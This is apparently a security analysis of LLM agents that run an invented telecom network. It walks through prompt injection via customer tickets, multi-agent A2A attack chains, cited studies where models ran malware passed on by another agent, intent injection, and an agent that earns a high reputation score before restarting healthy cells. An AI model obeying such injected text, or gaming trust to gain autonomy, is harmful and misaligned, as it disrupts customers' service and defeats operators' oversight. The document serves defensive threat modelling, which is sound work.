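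The most difficult case starts with a real fault. Suppose a cell is overloaded, and the operator's rules allow the agents either to lower the priority of video or to move some subscribers' sessions to another packet-forwarding function. If text in a ticket leads the supervisor to choose the option that is worse for a particular group of customers, the gate will allow it, because both options comply with the rules. The rules still limit the damage, because the attacker can achieve only what the gate would permit in an honest repair. Operators writing an automatic rule should therefore ask how much harm someone could do while obeying it.

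### Approvers with too many requests

Sending every doubtful case to an engineer helps only if the engineer has time to examine it. Three engineers who spend two minutes on each request can handle 90 an hour. If a storm produces 150 an hour, 60 are waiting after the first hour, and a new request has to wait 40 minutes. To keep up, the engineers would have to cut each review to 72 seconds. An attacker could create the same pressure by filing plausible tickets in bulk and hiding the harmful request among them.

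Strict security rules can add to engineers' workload. SEAgent, a defence developed by Ji and colleagues, tracks how information moves between agents and tools. One of its rules blocks consequential write actions that follow from unfiltered outside content. SEAgent stopped every attack in the researchers' benchmarks, but if an operator classified customers' tickets as unfiltered, it would block every significant repair that began with a ticket. The operator could have the software ask an engineer to approve these repairs instead, but that would bring back the queue of approval requests.

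Approval prompts can also cause privilege misconfiguration. When SEAgent asks for a decision, the user can refuse, allow the action once, or always allow that pattern. The last choice creates a permanent exception that overrides other rules. It is the quickest way for an engineer with 60 requests waiting to shorten the queue, but it leaves the agents with a permission that nobody may ever review.

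Operators can reduce the load by presenting related changes as one plan, so that an engineer approves the stadium repair as a whole instead of eight separate settings. Exceptions should expire after a few days. A cap on the number of requests any one source can trigger would make flooding harder, though it could delay genuine reports during a large outage. When the queue grows too long, the operator could suspend the agents' proposals in the affected area and fall back on the rule-based automation that already adjusts antennas after storms.

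## Attacks that pass from one agent to another

The operator owns all four agents in the invented network and can inspect their instructions and logs. Suppose it now lets its supervisor agent use A2A to consult a support agent run by the equipment vendor, whose engineers know the alarm codes best. The operator can't see the support agent's model, tools or documents, but the supervisor acts on its answers, so the support agent can indirectly reach all six of the operator's write tools.

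### From Agent Card to result

Suppose cell 41 near the stadium goes dead and raises an unfamiliar alarm. The supervisor consults the vendor and arranges a repair as follows.

1. The supervisor fetches the support agent's Agent Card from the vendor's web address or through the operator's own catalogue. An attacker who controls the address, or has slipped a false entry into the catalogue, can impersonate the vendor.
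2. The supervisor's model reads the skills on the card and decides that the support agent suits the job. The vendor wrote that list, and a list of skills doesn't prove that the agent has them. A false claim of expertise could attract tasks and the network details they contain.
3. The supervisor sends the task with an access token. Someone who has stolen the token can send tasks in the supervisor's name.
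4. The support agent works on the task and may ask for more input. A dishonest agent could use the question to obtain customers' details.
5. The support agent returns its diagnosis as an artifact. Hostile text from the vendor's documents can enter the supervisor's context window at this point.
6. The supervisor sends the RAN agent a repair task. Anyone who has recorded an earlier repair task can try to send it again.

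The last of these attacks is a replay, in which the attacker resends a message that the supervisor really did write, so nothing has to be forged. As with an approval used too late, a restart that was harmless the first time could cause an outage the second. Encryption stops outsiders from recording messages in transit, but not someone who can read a gateway's stored traffic.

To stop replays, the supervisor can sign each message m together with a unique identifier id(m) and the time of signing t(m). Software in front of the RAN agent then accepts a message only if the signature is valid and

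id(m) ∉ Seen and now − t(m) ≤ Δ

Here Seen is the list of identifiers the software has already handled, and Δ is the longest delay it allows. If Δ is two minutes and the clocks agree, the software has to remember each identifier for only two minutes, because it rejects anything older. A supervisor that gets no reply may legitimately send the same request again, and the software should then return the first result instead of restarting the cell a second time.

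### Four protocols compared

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, a February 2026 paper by researchers at the University of New Brunswick and Mastercard, compares A2A with MCP, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). Agora lets agents negotiate their own message formats through shared documents, and ANP helps agents find one another across the open internet.

The researchers followed NIST SP 800-30, a US government guide to risk assessment. They listed twelve weaknesses that can arise when someone sets up, operates or updates a system, such as missing identity checks or tokens that remain valid after an update. For each protocol they rated the likelihood L and the impact I of each weakness from 1 to 3, and calculated the risk as

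R = L × I

Scores of 1 and 2 count as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium, and 6 and 9 as high. A weakness with medium likelihood and high impact therefore scores 6 and counts as high risk.

The ratings come from specifications and design documents, because the protocols have had few public deployments. The researchers checked whether each protocol requires a safeguard, makes it optional or leaves it out. The ratings therefore indicate how much protection a protocol requires, not how often attacks succeed. An operator that adds a missing safeguard itself can be safer than the rating suggests.

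The paper considers setup the most important stage for security in all four protocols, since it establishes the identities and trust that later exchanges depend on. It describes these differences between the protocols:

| Protocol | How agents or servers identify themselves | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Tokens, which early versions lacked | Clients find servers by name and description, so impostors can use similar names |
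| A2A | OAuth 2.0, with signed tokens | Tokens may last too long and allow too much |
| Agora | Depends on the implementation | The design assumes that agents cooperate and has no explicit threat model |
| ANP | Decentralised cryptographic identifiers | Agents declare their own capabilities and can exaggerate them |

A2A sets no strict expiry time for tokens used in sensitive operations, and its tokens typically carry more privileges than a task needs. An attacker who steals one can therefore use it for a long time and for many purposes. The paper also describes shadowing, in which an attacker already in the path of an exchange alters the result after the caller has chosen the right agent.

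The paper's only measured case study is of MCP, so its ratings of A2A are expert judgement. The ratings also predate A2A version 1.0, which the protocol's maintainers froze the following month, so operators should check each criticism against the current specification.

### The origin of the 82.4% figure

In their July 2026 survey, Ameur and colleagues report that attacks through another agent compromised 82.4% of tested models, compared with 52.9% through retrieved documents and 41.2% through direct injection. These figures match the first version of *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), a study from July 2025. A later version of the study replaced all three:

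| Route | First version (17 models) | Later version (18 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 41.2% | 94.4% |
| Retrieved document | 52.9% | 83.3% |
| Another agent | 82.4% | 100% |

The researchers counted a model as compromised if it installed and ran their malware, which then opened a connection back to the attacker. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Opus, several Gemini models, and open models including Llama, Mistral and Qwen. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

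In the direct test, a user sent the malicious request to an agent that could run commands on a computer. In the document test, a similar agent retrieved a file with the request hidden in white text on a white background. In the third test, one agent read the file and passed the request to a second agent, which could run commands. The researchers had instructed every command-running agent to work securely.

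The later version tried six different prompts and counted a model as vulnerable if any of up to 18 attempts succeeded. Its figures therefore describe what a persistent attacker can achieve, and they are high even when single attempts usually fail. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of 18 attempts would succeed about 85% of the time.

In their survey, Ameur and colleagues argue that models which resist a direct attack will obey another agent, because safety training deals with requests from people. The revised results also weaken this conclusion. In the first version, attacks through another agent compromised twice as many models as direct requests did, but in the later version the difference is one model.

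Comparing the same prompt across routes is fairer. One prompt compromised all 18 models through another agent. In the study, that prompt's average success rate over all three routes was 85.2%, which implies an average of about 78% for the other two. Going through another agent still helps the attacker, but by much less than the original figures suggest.

Models also differed in which attacks they resisted. In the first version, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus were among at least six models that resisted both other attacks but ran the malware for another agent. Gemini 2.5 Flash did the opposite. That version's tables are also inconsistent about whether Llama 3 8B resisted the direct attack, so the 41.2% could be 35.3%.

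The reason the second agent obeyed is also uncertain. Its instructions included a statement that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations, which may explain some of its obedience. However, an operator would probably give its RAN agent similar instructions, so the result is still relevant.

The researchers also tested three models with narrower tools. When the second agent could only check whether a network address responded, it took the address from the request and ignored the rest, so the attack failed. The same tool did not stop attacks made through direct requests or poisoned documents. When the second agent instead had a file-search tool that could also run other programs, the attack through another agent succeeded with all three models.

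The RAN agent's tools are more like the address checker, since they take a cell number or a new setting. But a false restart doesn't need a hidden command, because a cell number is the restart tool's normal input.

### When a genuine agent passes on a false repair

An operator might argue that such attacks matter less between companies that know each other, because it could admit only agents from suppliers under contract and verify the sender of every message. These checks would shut out impostors, and a supplier whose agent caused an outage could lose its contract.

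Authentication achieves this, but it proves only who sent a message, and the sender may have taken the content from someone else. For example, the vendor's support agent might also learn from repair notes from other operators' agents.

1. A technician working for another operator writes a false repair note. It claims that after this alarm, engineers must restart the neighbouring cells as well.
2. That operator's service agent sends the note to the vendor's support agent. The vendor verifies the sender and stores the note.
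3. The invented operator's supervisor asks about the alarm on cell 41. The support agent finds the note and recommends restarting the neighbours.
4. The supervisor verifies that the answer came from the vendor. It then tells the RAN agent to restart the neighbours, including cell 14.
5. The RAN agent verifies the supervisor and sends the commands. The neighbours had been carrying the dead cell's traffic, so the stadium loses service altogether.

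Every message came from the agent named as its sender. The threat of losing a contract would not deter the technician, who works for neither the vendor nor the operator that suffers the outage. The operator would also struggle to find the cause, because its records stop at the vendor's support agent.

The same chain can fail without an attacker. Ameur and colleagues describe cascading hallucinations, in which one agent invents a claim, the next agent builds on it, and memory or further messages may reinforce it. If the support agent had made up the advice about neighbouring cells, the supervisor would have received it with the same valid signature.

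The neighbours are busy, so the gate's traffic condition for restarts would prevent this outage, but it would not stop a note that recommended small tilt changes.

### Identity across companies

The NGMN Alliance wants each agent to keep a stable identity throughout its life, while its access to network systems expires soon after each task. In the stadium case, the operator could then block the support agent everywhere once it had traced the bad advice. This is harder across company boundaries because, NGMN finds, current frameworks don't define how to manage agents' identities across domains. Ameur and colleagues say that 3GPP, which writes the main mobile standards, has not yet specified how to tie tokens to short-lived agents.

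For example, the vendor might start a new copy of its support agent for every task and delete it afterwards. A permanent identity for each copy would be of little use, but if all copies shared one identity, it would be hard to tell which copy sent a message. The vendor could give each software version a lasting identity and each copy a temporary one linked to it.

NGMN also proposes that agents agree in advance on how to prove the source of a message, protect its content and verify results, and that they state whether they can change these rules during a task. Allowing changes is risky because an attacker could push the agents towards a weaker method. The operator should set a minimum level of protection that its agents can't lower through negotiation.

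Telecom versions of A2A could make messages easier to check. NGMN says the industry lacks a widely adopted, telecom-ready protocol with shared meanings for agents' messages. It calls work on A2A and its telecom extension, A2A-T, promising, but adds that another variant of A2A might be controversial. Shared meanings matter for security because "restart" could refer to one cell or a whole site. If the message had to name the object and the action in fixed fields, a gateway could check them without interpreting free text.

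The format of messages matters too. Ameur and colleagues report that TM Forum's protocol for coordinating agents lacks a binding format for encoding messages. Two companies that encode messages differently need a translator between them. If the translator alters a message, the original signature no longer matches, so the receiver has to trust the translator as well as the sender.

### Permitted callers and origin labels

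Each agent can use a list of permitted callers to decide whose tasks to accept. The RAN agent's list would contain only the supervisor, so neither the support agent nor someone with the diagnosis agent's login could send that agent a task directly. The list doesn't help in the stadium case, because the order to restart the neighbours comes from the supervisor, which is on the list.

The operator can add protection by restricting what each pair of agents may exchange. The support agent needs to explain an alarm code, but not to choose which cell to repair. The operator's software could accept only the name of a fault and a repair from a fixed list, then take the cell number from the original alarm. This would remove the false advice about the neighbouring cells, much as the second agent in the experiment ignored everything except the address. It would also remove correct advice about neighbouring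 cells, so an engineer would have to deal with those faults.

Origin labels record where information came from, so that later agents know how far to rely on it. Suppose the operator gives its own measurements level 2, information from suppliers level 1 and text from strangers level 0. Its software could then label anything an agent writes according to the least trusted input:

ℓ(output) = min(ℓ(input₁), …, ℓ(inputₙ))

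A plan that draws on the operator's telemetry and the support agent's diagnosis would get a level 1 label. The gate could then require an engineer's approval for restarts based on anything below level 2. The software has to attach the label, because an agent that has accepted a false claim may present it as fact.

In the stadium case, the support agent's diagnosis should carry level 0 because it came from a technician the operator doesn't know. But A2A doesn't show the operator what the support agent has read, so the operator depends on the vendor to report this honestly. The safe choice is to label everything from outside agents level 0. Like SEAgent's rule on outside content, this would apply to nearly every repair. Labels are therefore more useful for deciding which claims need independent confirmation than for blocking every action influenced by outside text.

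### Reputation scores

NGMN proposes scoring agents on their past behaviour. A separate module would record what each agent agreed to do, collect feedback on whether it did so, and issue credentials that tie the resulting scores to its identity. Older results would count for less, and feedback could be weighted by who gave it. Agents with higher scores would receive more tasks, wider access and eventually more autonomy.

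NGMN leaves the scoring rules open. A simple one would be

Sₙ = λSₙ₋₁ + (1 − λ)yₙ

where yₙ is 1 if the nth task went well and 0 if it didn't, and λ sets how slowly old results fade. Suppose an outside supplier provides a new RAN agent that makes hundreds of correct tilt changes, so that its score is practically 1. The operator lets any agent with a score of at least 0.9 restart cells without approval. The agent then begins to restart healthy cells, either because the supplier planned this or because someone has tampered with it.

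If λ is 0.95, the score falls to 0.95 after the first harmful restart, 0.9025 after the second and about 0.86 after the third. The second score is still just above the threshold, so the agent can cause three outages before it loses its permission. If λ is 0.8, the agent loses its permission after one outage but gets it back after four successful tasks.

No choice of λ prevents the first outage, because the score doesn't show what the agent will do next. By a common statistical rule, 300 tasks without a failure suggest a failure rate below about 1%. This assumes that the agent will keep behaving as before, but an attacker who is waiting for more authority plans to act differently after getting it. Good tilt changes are also weak evidence that the agent will handle restarts safely, so the operator should at least keep separate scores for different actions.

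Feedback can be misleading too. In the stadium case, the RAN agent carried out the restarts as the supervisor asked. If the scoring module records only completed commands, the RAN agent's score would go up after it had cut off the stadium. The module would have to check what happened to customers' calls, and even then it might attribute the outage to the RAN agent when the advice came from the vendor. A malicious agent could also file false complaints about a competitor to receive the competitor's tasks.

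A stable identity also lets an agent keep its score after the agent itself has changed. NGMN acknowledges that an agent may no longer pass its certification after it has learned from experience. The same is true if the supplier replaces the agent's model. After either change, the operator could return the agent to supervised operation until it has built up a new record.

Despite these problems, scores could help the operator notice declining performance and decide which agents' work engineers should check most often. But a high score is a poor reason to remove limits on harmful actions, because the agents with the best scores could then do the most damage.

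## What agents can reach through radio and core network interfaces

Each of the invented operator's six write tools sends its commands through a network interface. The interface determines how fast a wrong command takes effect, how many customers it affects and what other software checks it on the way.

O-RAN networks have two controllers for the radio side. The non-real-time controller has a view of the whole network. According to *From Telemetry to Intelligence*, it usually makes decisions that take more than a second, while the near-real-time controller usually responds to radio measurements in 10 milliseconds to one second. Both run applications, called rApps on the slower controller and xApps on the faster one, that may come from other suppliers.

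R1 connects the rApps to the slower controller, and A1 connects that controller to the faster one. E2 carries measurements from the base stations to the faster controller and commands back to them. O1 is for managing and configuring all this equipment.

In the core, the network exposure function (NEF) lets outside software use selected services. Ameur and colleagues describe it as a secure boundary for external agents. The policy control function (PCF) decides how the core treats each session, including its traffic priority.

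| Interface | What an agent can read or change | Speed of a change | Who is affected | Existing protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Reads network data; requests changes through A1 or O1 | Over a second | Anyone in the area the rApp may manage | A login and permissions for each rApp |
| A1 | Sets policies for the faster controller and sends it background information | Over a second to issue; xApps then act within a second | One phone, a group of phones or whole cells | Encryption, if enforced; a format check |
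| E2 | Reads radio measurements; orders handovers, power levels and similar | 10 milliseconds to a second | Phones on the controlled base stations | Encryption and authentication, if enforced |
| O1 | Reads alarms and performance data; changes settings, restarts equipment | Seconds to minutes | Everyone using that equipment | Encrypted sessions, access rules for each login |
| NEF | Reads a phone's location or status; requests better quality | Usually seconds | Mostly the subscriber named in the request | Authentication and authorisation of each outside application |
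| PCF | Changes priority, speed limits and other session rules | Usually seconds, including for running sessions | One subscriber or everyone in a slice | Authentication between core functions; no direct outside access |

The last column lists the available protection, which an operator may not have switched on. *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* (2026) warns that differences in how operators configure encryption leave a gap between the specifications and real networks.

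In such a network, the RAN agent would run as an rApp. It would normally use O1 to restart cells and change antenna tilt and transmit power, and it could change handovers with an A1 policy. The core agent would change traffic policy through the PCF.

### How close a model gets to the radio

Researchers disagree about how far down this chain a language model should act. The agent in *LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation in O-RAN* can ask for more evidence and propose a change, but only separate software can apply the change, after an operator approves it. In *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026), a model on the slower controller decides every few minutes how to divide radio capacity between slices and sends the result over A1. *EvoRIC* (2026) goes furthest. Its small model runs on the faster controller and writes a list of power levels in under a second. Software validates the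 list before sending it to the base station over E2.

An engineer has time to approve a policy that changes every few minutes, but not one that changes every second. A model's decisions on the faster controller can therefore only be checked automatically, and the checks must run in the same second as the model.

Researchers have seldom measured whether agents make decisions within the time available. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 139 groups of studies on software that interprets requests and makes network decisions. Fifty claimed that their software was fast enough for a control loop or time budget, but only four supported the claim with matching measurements. In one of the review's own tests, decisions met a ten-second budget when requests arrived one at a time, but none did at about five requests a second, because they had to queue. An attacker who could send many plausible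 requests might therefore make an agent miss its deadlines without deceiving it.

### Attacks on the O-RAN interfaces

*A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) collects published attacks on each part of the system. If an operator doesn't strictly enforce encryption on A1, an attacker on the same local network can intercept traffic between the two controllers and read or alter policies. Malicious xApps have falsified radio measurements inside the faster controller. An attack called Bearer Migration Poisoning uses that controller to send customers' traffic down routes that lead nowhere. Studies cited in *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) link denial of service and interception on E2 to weak authentication and encryption.

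These attacks work without a language model. They show what an attacker can do after gaining access to an interface, and an agent with write access already has that access. Encrypting A1 keeps outsiders from altering the RAN agent's policies, but it doesn't stop the agent from sending mistaken policies itself.

### A harmful radio policy

Suppose cells 14 and 15 both cover the stadium. Cell 14 serves 400 phones and cell 15 serves 300, and each has room for 500. The supervisor concludes from a false ticket that cell 14 is failing, so it asks the RAN agent to move customers away.

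1. The RAN agent writes an A1 policy that bars phones from cell 14 and sends them to cell 15.
2. The faster controller checks the policy's format. In the open-source version from O-RAN SC, a community that writes O-RAN software, the A1 component compares each policy with the schema for its type, then passes it to running xApps. This policy names real cells and uses permitted values, so it passes.
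3. An xApp reads the latest measurements over E2 and orders the handovers.
4. The base stations acknowledge the orders, and the agent's tool reports success.
5. Cell 15 now has 700 phones and room for 500, so calls drop. Phones that try to return to cell 14 can't, because the policy is still in force.
6. The diagnosis agent looks again and finds that cell 14 carries no traffic, which seems to confirm the false ticket.
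7. After ten minutes without traffic, cell 14 meets the condition for an automatic restart that an earlier section proposed. The RAN agent restarts it, so even an engineer who spots the mistake has to wait for the cell to come back.

The policy caused the reading that the restart rule relied on. Comparing the cell with its neighbours wouldn't help, since the neighbour really is overloaded. The restart gate would also have to check whether a policy was keeping phones away from the cell.

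It would be better to stop the policy at the first step with a feasibility check. If cell j has nⱼ phones and room for cⱼ, and the policy would send it mⱼ more, the gate can require

nⱼ + mⱼ ≤ cⱼ for every receiving cell j

Here 300 + 400 is more than 500, so the gate blocks it. Li and colleagues note that 3GPP's standard for managing intents already includes feasibility checks before fulfilment, and that an answer in the correct format can still exceed a shared quota. They also recommend against treating an acknowledgement as proof that service has improved, because only a later measurement can show that.

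Conventional software should check whether any of the available options is acceptable. In Li and colleagues' tests, a decision engine had to detect when none was. It did so for 45 of 48 service contracts but only 4 of 120 infeasible network routes, so good results on one kind of task did not predict good results on the other.

The check also needs true measurements. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) cites a detector that caught 62% to 99% of poisoned measurements, depending on how far the attacker had exaggerated them. In the paper's own attack, the attacker creates real load, which the network reports accurately. The paper proves that below a certain threshold, no detector can distinguish this load from normal use, however much data it was trained on. Someone streaming video on several phones could therefore influence the gate's decision about a cell even when the measurements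 are accurate.

### A policy change that spreads through a slice

Suppose the invented operator has one slice (a virtual network) for households and small businesses across the country. The supervisor asks the core agent to lower the priority of video around the stadium, but the core agent leaves the area field blank, and the tool treats a blank field as the whole slice.

1. The PCF receives a valid rule that gives video low priority in this slice.
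2. It sends new instructions for the affected sessions to the function that manages them.
3. That function updates the packet-forwarding functions and the base stations.
4. At first hardly anyone notices, because priority matters only where there is more traffic than capacity.
5. In the evening, a cell near a clinic in another city fills up. It can carry 100 megabits per second, but video needs 80 and everything else needs 60. If all traffic were treated alike, video would get about 57. Under the new rule the other traffic takes its full 60 first, which leaves 40 for video, and the clinic's video consultations freeze.
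6. The clinic files a ticket. The diagnosis agent finds a busy but healthy cell, and nothing in its readings points to a repair made hours earlier in another city.

The radio policy caused damage within minutes, close to the fault. Because the damage here is scattered and delayed, an engineer watching the stadium after the change would see the change succeed.

A gate could prevent the mistake by counting the sessions a rule would affect and sending any rule that affects more than, say, 5,000 to an engineer. The tool should also reject a blank area field instead of treating it as "everywhere".

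This rule would not have applied to the clinic if it had its own slice, but slices still compete for the same radio capacity. If the core agent guaranteed a broadcaster's slice 70 of the cell's 100 megabits, everybody else would have to share the other 30. *AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) lists resource starvation and leakage between slices as the primary security concerns with slicing.

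Other core functions may not catch a bad instruction. The Hacker News' *Researchers Report 84 Flaws in 4G and 5G Cores* (2026) reports that a study from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore found 84 previously unknown flaws in seven open-source cores, 83 of which have been confirmed. The researchers traced them all to core functions accepting messages from one another without checking them properly. In one case, a duplicate identifier in a message to a packet-forwarding function let an attacker hijack a customer's session.

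An attacker needs access to the core's internal interfaces to exploit these flaws. The core agent's tools have some of that access. However, a tool that changes traffic policy does not need to send messages directly to a packet-forwarding function, so the operator should block that route.

### Intent injection

Suppose the invented operator gives the stadium's management company an API key, a secret code that lets its software submit intents such as "keep the ticket gates connected". Somebody steals the key and submits an intent to discard the gates' traffic.

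Researchers at the University of Ottawa and Nokia Bell Labs studied intent injection attacks in 2026. Help Net Security's *Intent injection attacks are a new worry for AI-native 6G networks* describes their threat model, in which an attacker with a compromised API key hides malicious intents among legitimate ones. These intents could, among other things, deny service, redirect traffic or create back doors, but the experiments covered only detection.

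Intent injection, in which the attacker supplies the agent's goal G, differs from prompt injection, in which hostile text in the agent's observation oₜ leads it away from G. The agent may understand the attacker's request and carry it out correctly, and the attack would work just as well on a system without a language model. Masking the text in logs does not stop intent injection, and a gate that compares each command with the assigned task would let the commands through because the attacker wrote the task.

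An attack can combine prompt injection with a harmful intent from a valid sender. If a forged ticket leads an agent to submit a harmful intent to another system, the attack starts as prompt injection, but the intent reaches the second system from a valid sender.

Intent systems often have little defence against this. According to *A Secured Intent-Based Networking (sIBN) with Data-Driven Time-Aware Intrusion Detection* (2025), existing systems can check an intent's syntax and structure but can't assess its integrity before carrying it out.

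The Ottawa and Nokia researchers created 1,100 intents, partly with a language model's help. For the malicious ones, they wrote 20 basic attacks and nine variants of each. In one variant, a rule that dropped and logged traffic became one that sent the traffic nowhere and kept only limited logs. To imitate ambiguous cases, they relabelled 40 malicious intents as benign and 90 benign ones as malicious. They arranged the intents so that the malicious ones arrived at a steady average pace, at random, at a rising rate or at a falling rate.

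| Detector | What it judges | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| List of 88 suspicious terms | Single requests | About 10% of malicious intents |
| Earlier machine-learning detector | Single requests | Roughly half to 60% of malicious cases |
| New detector trained on labelled examples | Runs of up to six requests | About 75% to 96% of runs containing an attack |
| New detector trained only on normal activity | Runs of up to six requests | The most in three of the four patterns; about two thirds at a steady pace |

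Of the intents the term list flagged, 96% were labelled malicious, but it missed nearly all the malicious ones. An attacker can describe the same action in many ways.

Judging runs may help less than it appears to. If a detector catches 55% of single malicious requests and a run contains two, it has about an 80% chance of catching at least one, assuming the chances are independent. When the detector flags a run, a person must still find the bad request among up to six, and the system may already have carried out the first few.

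Help Net Security does not give the two new detectors' false-alarm rates, which matter a great deal when attacks are rare. Suppose an operator handles 10,000 runs a day, ten of them malicious. A detector that caught 90% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2% of normal runs would raise nine true alarms and about 200 false ones. The constructed data set adds to the uncertainty, because real customers' requests may vary far more.

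*Enhancing Secure Intent-Based Networking with an Agentic AI* (2026) recommends strong authentication, authorisation and records that tie each intent to a verified identity. An attacker with a stolen key can pass simple authentication, so narrow permissions give more protection here. The stadium company's key should cover only its own equipment and a short list of outcomes. That list need not include cutting off the ticket gates, and a request to do so could require confirmation through a second channel.

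### Network APIs for outside agents

Operators also sell access to some network functions. A bank can check whether a customer's number has recently moved to a new SIM card, which may be a sign that a fraudster persuaded the operator to move it in order to receive the customer's login codes. Other services report a phone's location or improve its connection for a limited time. According to GSMA's *When AI Agents Come Calling, Will Your Network Be Ready?*, an account of a session at its 2026 Barcelona congress, the authentication and fraud checks are already in use and the connection-quality service is approaching commercial deployment.

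Agents are becoming customers for these services. CAMARA, an open-source project hosted by the Linux Foundation, writes common definitions for network APIs. Its *In Concert* (2026) proposes a layer that would make these APIs available through MCP and requires decisions based on them to respect consent and privacy. In CAMARA's *2026-03-09 Commonalities MCP Enablement Program Minutes* (2026), Ludovic Robert reported positive experiences at the operator Orange but said user consent and the context an agent needs were still open issues.

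A bank's program makes the same call at the same point in every payment, but the operators on GSMA's panel said agents would call APIs in unexpected combinations and at unpredictable frequency. They said security design must account for this.

An agent can track someone by asking repeatedly where their phone is, even if each answer reveals little. For example, an API might only answer yes or no to whether a phone is inside a given area, and refuse areas smaller than about 12 square kilometres. An agent that starts with a city of 400 square kilometres and halves the area with each question reaches that minimum in five questions. If it repeats them every hour, it has a record of the person's movements. The operator therefore has to limit how many questions a company's agents can ask in total about one person.

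A SIM-swap check changes nothing in the network either, but a fraudster could use it to learn whether a bank is likely to be suspicious. A yes-or-no answer is enough for most payments and reveals less than the exact date of the swap.

Requests for better quality do change the network. If 500 spectators' agents each request a guaranteed 2 megabits per second, they request 1,000 megabits per second in total, which is too much for a cell that can carry 600. No one has attacked the network, and each request may be within its customer's contract. The operator needs to limit guarantees per cell as well as per customer, or they will leave no capacity for other users.

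Consent is hardest to check when the agent acts for someone other than the subscriber. A delivery company's agent may claim that a customer agreed to share their location, but a valid company login doesn't prove it. The operator should get consent directly from the subscriber, record its purpose and expiry date, and check that record on every API call.

### Testing a change on a digital twin

In the stadium case, a digital twin (a simulated copy of the network) with current figures would predict 700 phones on cell 15 and show the overload before any real customer lost a call. It could also reveal effects that no written rule covers, such as a gap between two antennas.

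The twin has to include everyone the change could affect. A twin of only the stadium district would leave out the clinic, which is in another city, and so would show the core agent's video rule working as intended.

The digital twin also has to match the present network. Gaba and colleagues list a mismatch between the two among the specific risks for agents in 6G networks. If the last update came before the match, the twin might show two half-empty cells and approve the handovers. One precaution is to compare the twin's prediction of the current load with live readings before trusting its forecast. This catches stale data but not falsified data, because the same false measurements would appear in both the twin and the live readings.

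Digital twins are best suited to slow, wide-reaching changes. They are of little use for commands that must take effect within a second, so the operator has to rely on preset limits for those.

### Value ranges and rate limits

Permitted value ranges are quick to check and hard for a model to bypass through persuasion. They would stop an agent from setting a cell's power to zero, but they didn't stop either of the harmful changes above because each individual value was normal. Limits on the combined load on a cell and the number of sessions affected would have been useful in those cases, but a gate has to calculate these figures from live data.

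Rate limits can serve stability or security, but a limit chosen for one may do little for the other. O-RAN SC's *Requirements for the Non-RT RIC project* bars the slower controller from updating the same parameter for a given controller or radio function more than once a second. This prevents rapid oscillation, but an attacker could still make 3,600 changes an hour, and the harmful handover policy needed only one. A security limit should depend on how much harm each change can do, for example by allowing only one restart an hour.

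### Rollback and lasting harm

The same O-RAN SC requirements include a fallback mechanism, such as one that restores the previous policy or configuration when performance drops sharply. A1 suits this well because, as *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* notes, operators can build version control, conflict detection and rollback into the interface. In the stadium case, withdrawing the A1 policy would let phones use cell 14 again within seconds, unless someone had restarted the cell.

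First, a person or a system has to notice the harm. In *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026), conventional software deploys the policies that agents propose. If an admitted intent misses any of its performance targets, the software marks the deployment as non-compliant and calls a diagnosis agent. This can detect harm to customers whose service has such targets. The clinic has an ordinary contract and no registered intent, so its frozen video calls would not trigger either step.

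If a bad policy drops 40 calls a minute, and the operator takes 15 minutes to notice it and one minute to reverse it, customers lose 640 calls. Faster rollback software could save at most 40 of these, while noticing the problem in five minutes would save 400.

Restoring an old setting can also cause a new fault. An engineer might take a third cell out of service after the bad policy goes in. If the previous policy sent phones to that cell, restoring that policy would cut them off. The rollback therefore has to pass the same feasibility check as any other change, although the operator may want a faster process for replacing a setting that is plainly causing an outage.

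Some harm remains after every setting is restored. An emergency call that failed during those 16 minutes can't be made again at the moment it was needed. Nobody can recall a person's location once an outside agent has received it, or a bank payment that went through because of a SIM-swap check. If a malicious intent diverts traffic to an attacker, the attacker still has any data they copied after the route is restored.

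These cases need a check before the action, even when the command is technically easy to reverse. The gate should verify consent before the agent answers a location request, and confirm that another cell can take emergency calls before allowing a change that could interrupt them. The malicious variant that reduced logging also destroys the evidence needed to investigate it, so the operator's protected log should record every intent as well as every change.

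## Methods for modelling threats to systems of agents

Threat-modelling methods help an analyst search the invented network for attacks more systematically than by studying one attack at a time, which finds only the attacks that come to mind. The consultancy Shostack + Friends organises threat modelling for any system around four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the work was good enough. The main methods differ mostly in how they help the team work out what can go wrong.

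One threat is enough to compare the methods. In the false ticket example from the earlier sections, someone who can use only the customer web form files a false ticket, which eventually leads the RAN agent to restart cell 14 even though the cell is healthy.

### STRIDE and the data-flow diagram

STRIDE is a list of six types of threat that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg drew up at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride*. Spoofing means pretending to be someone else, and tampering means changing data or code without permission. Repudiation means denying an action when nobody can prove it happened. The other three are information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

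The analyst starts by drawing a data-flow diagram. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* that the basic version has four kinds of element: external entities (people and other systems outside the system), processes, data stores and data flows. A chart shows which of the six threat types to consider for each kind. In the usual chart, all six apply to processes. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data stores and data flows, while spoofing and repudiation apply to external entities. The analyst works through the diagram and lists the threats to each element.

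The false ticket would appear in several places on that list.

| Part of the diagram | Type of threat | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket text going to the diagnosis agent | Tampering | A stranger's words change what the agent reports |
| Report going to the supervisor | Tampering | A false fault arrives as a colleague's finding |
| Supervisor | Repudiation | The log shows the restart but not the ticket behind it |
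| RAN agent | Elevation of privilege | A customer causes a restart they have no right to order |
| Restart tool | Denial of service | Phones on cell 14 lose service |

STRIDE covers the whole threat here, but splits it into five findings. A hurried analyst might dismiss them one by one, because the web form works as intended, encryption protects the report and the RAN agent has a valid login. The method doesn't require the analyst to consider the findings together.

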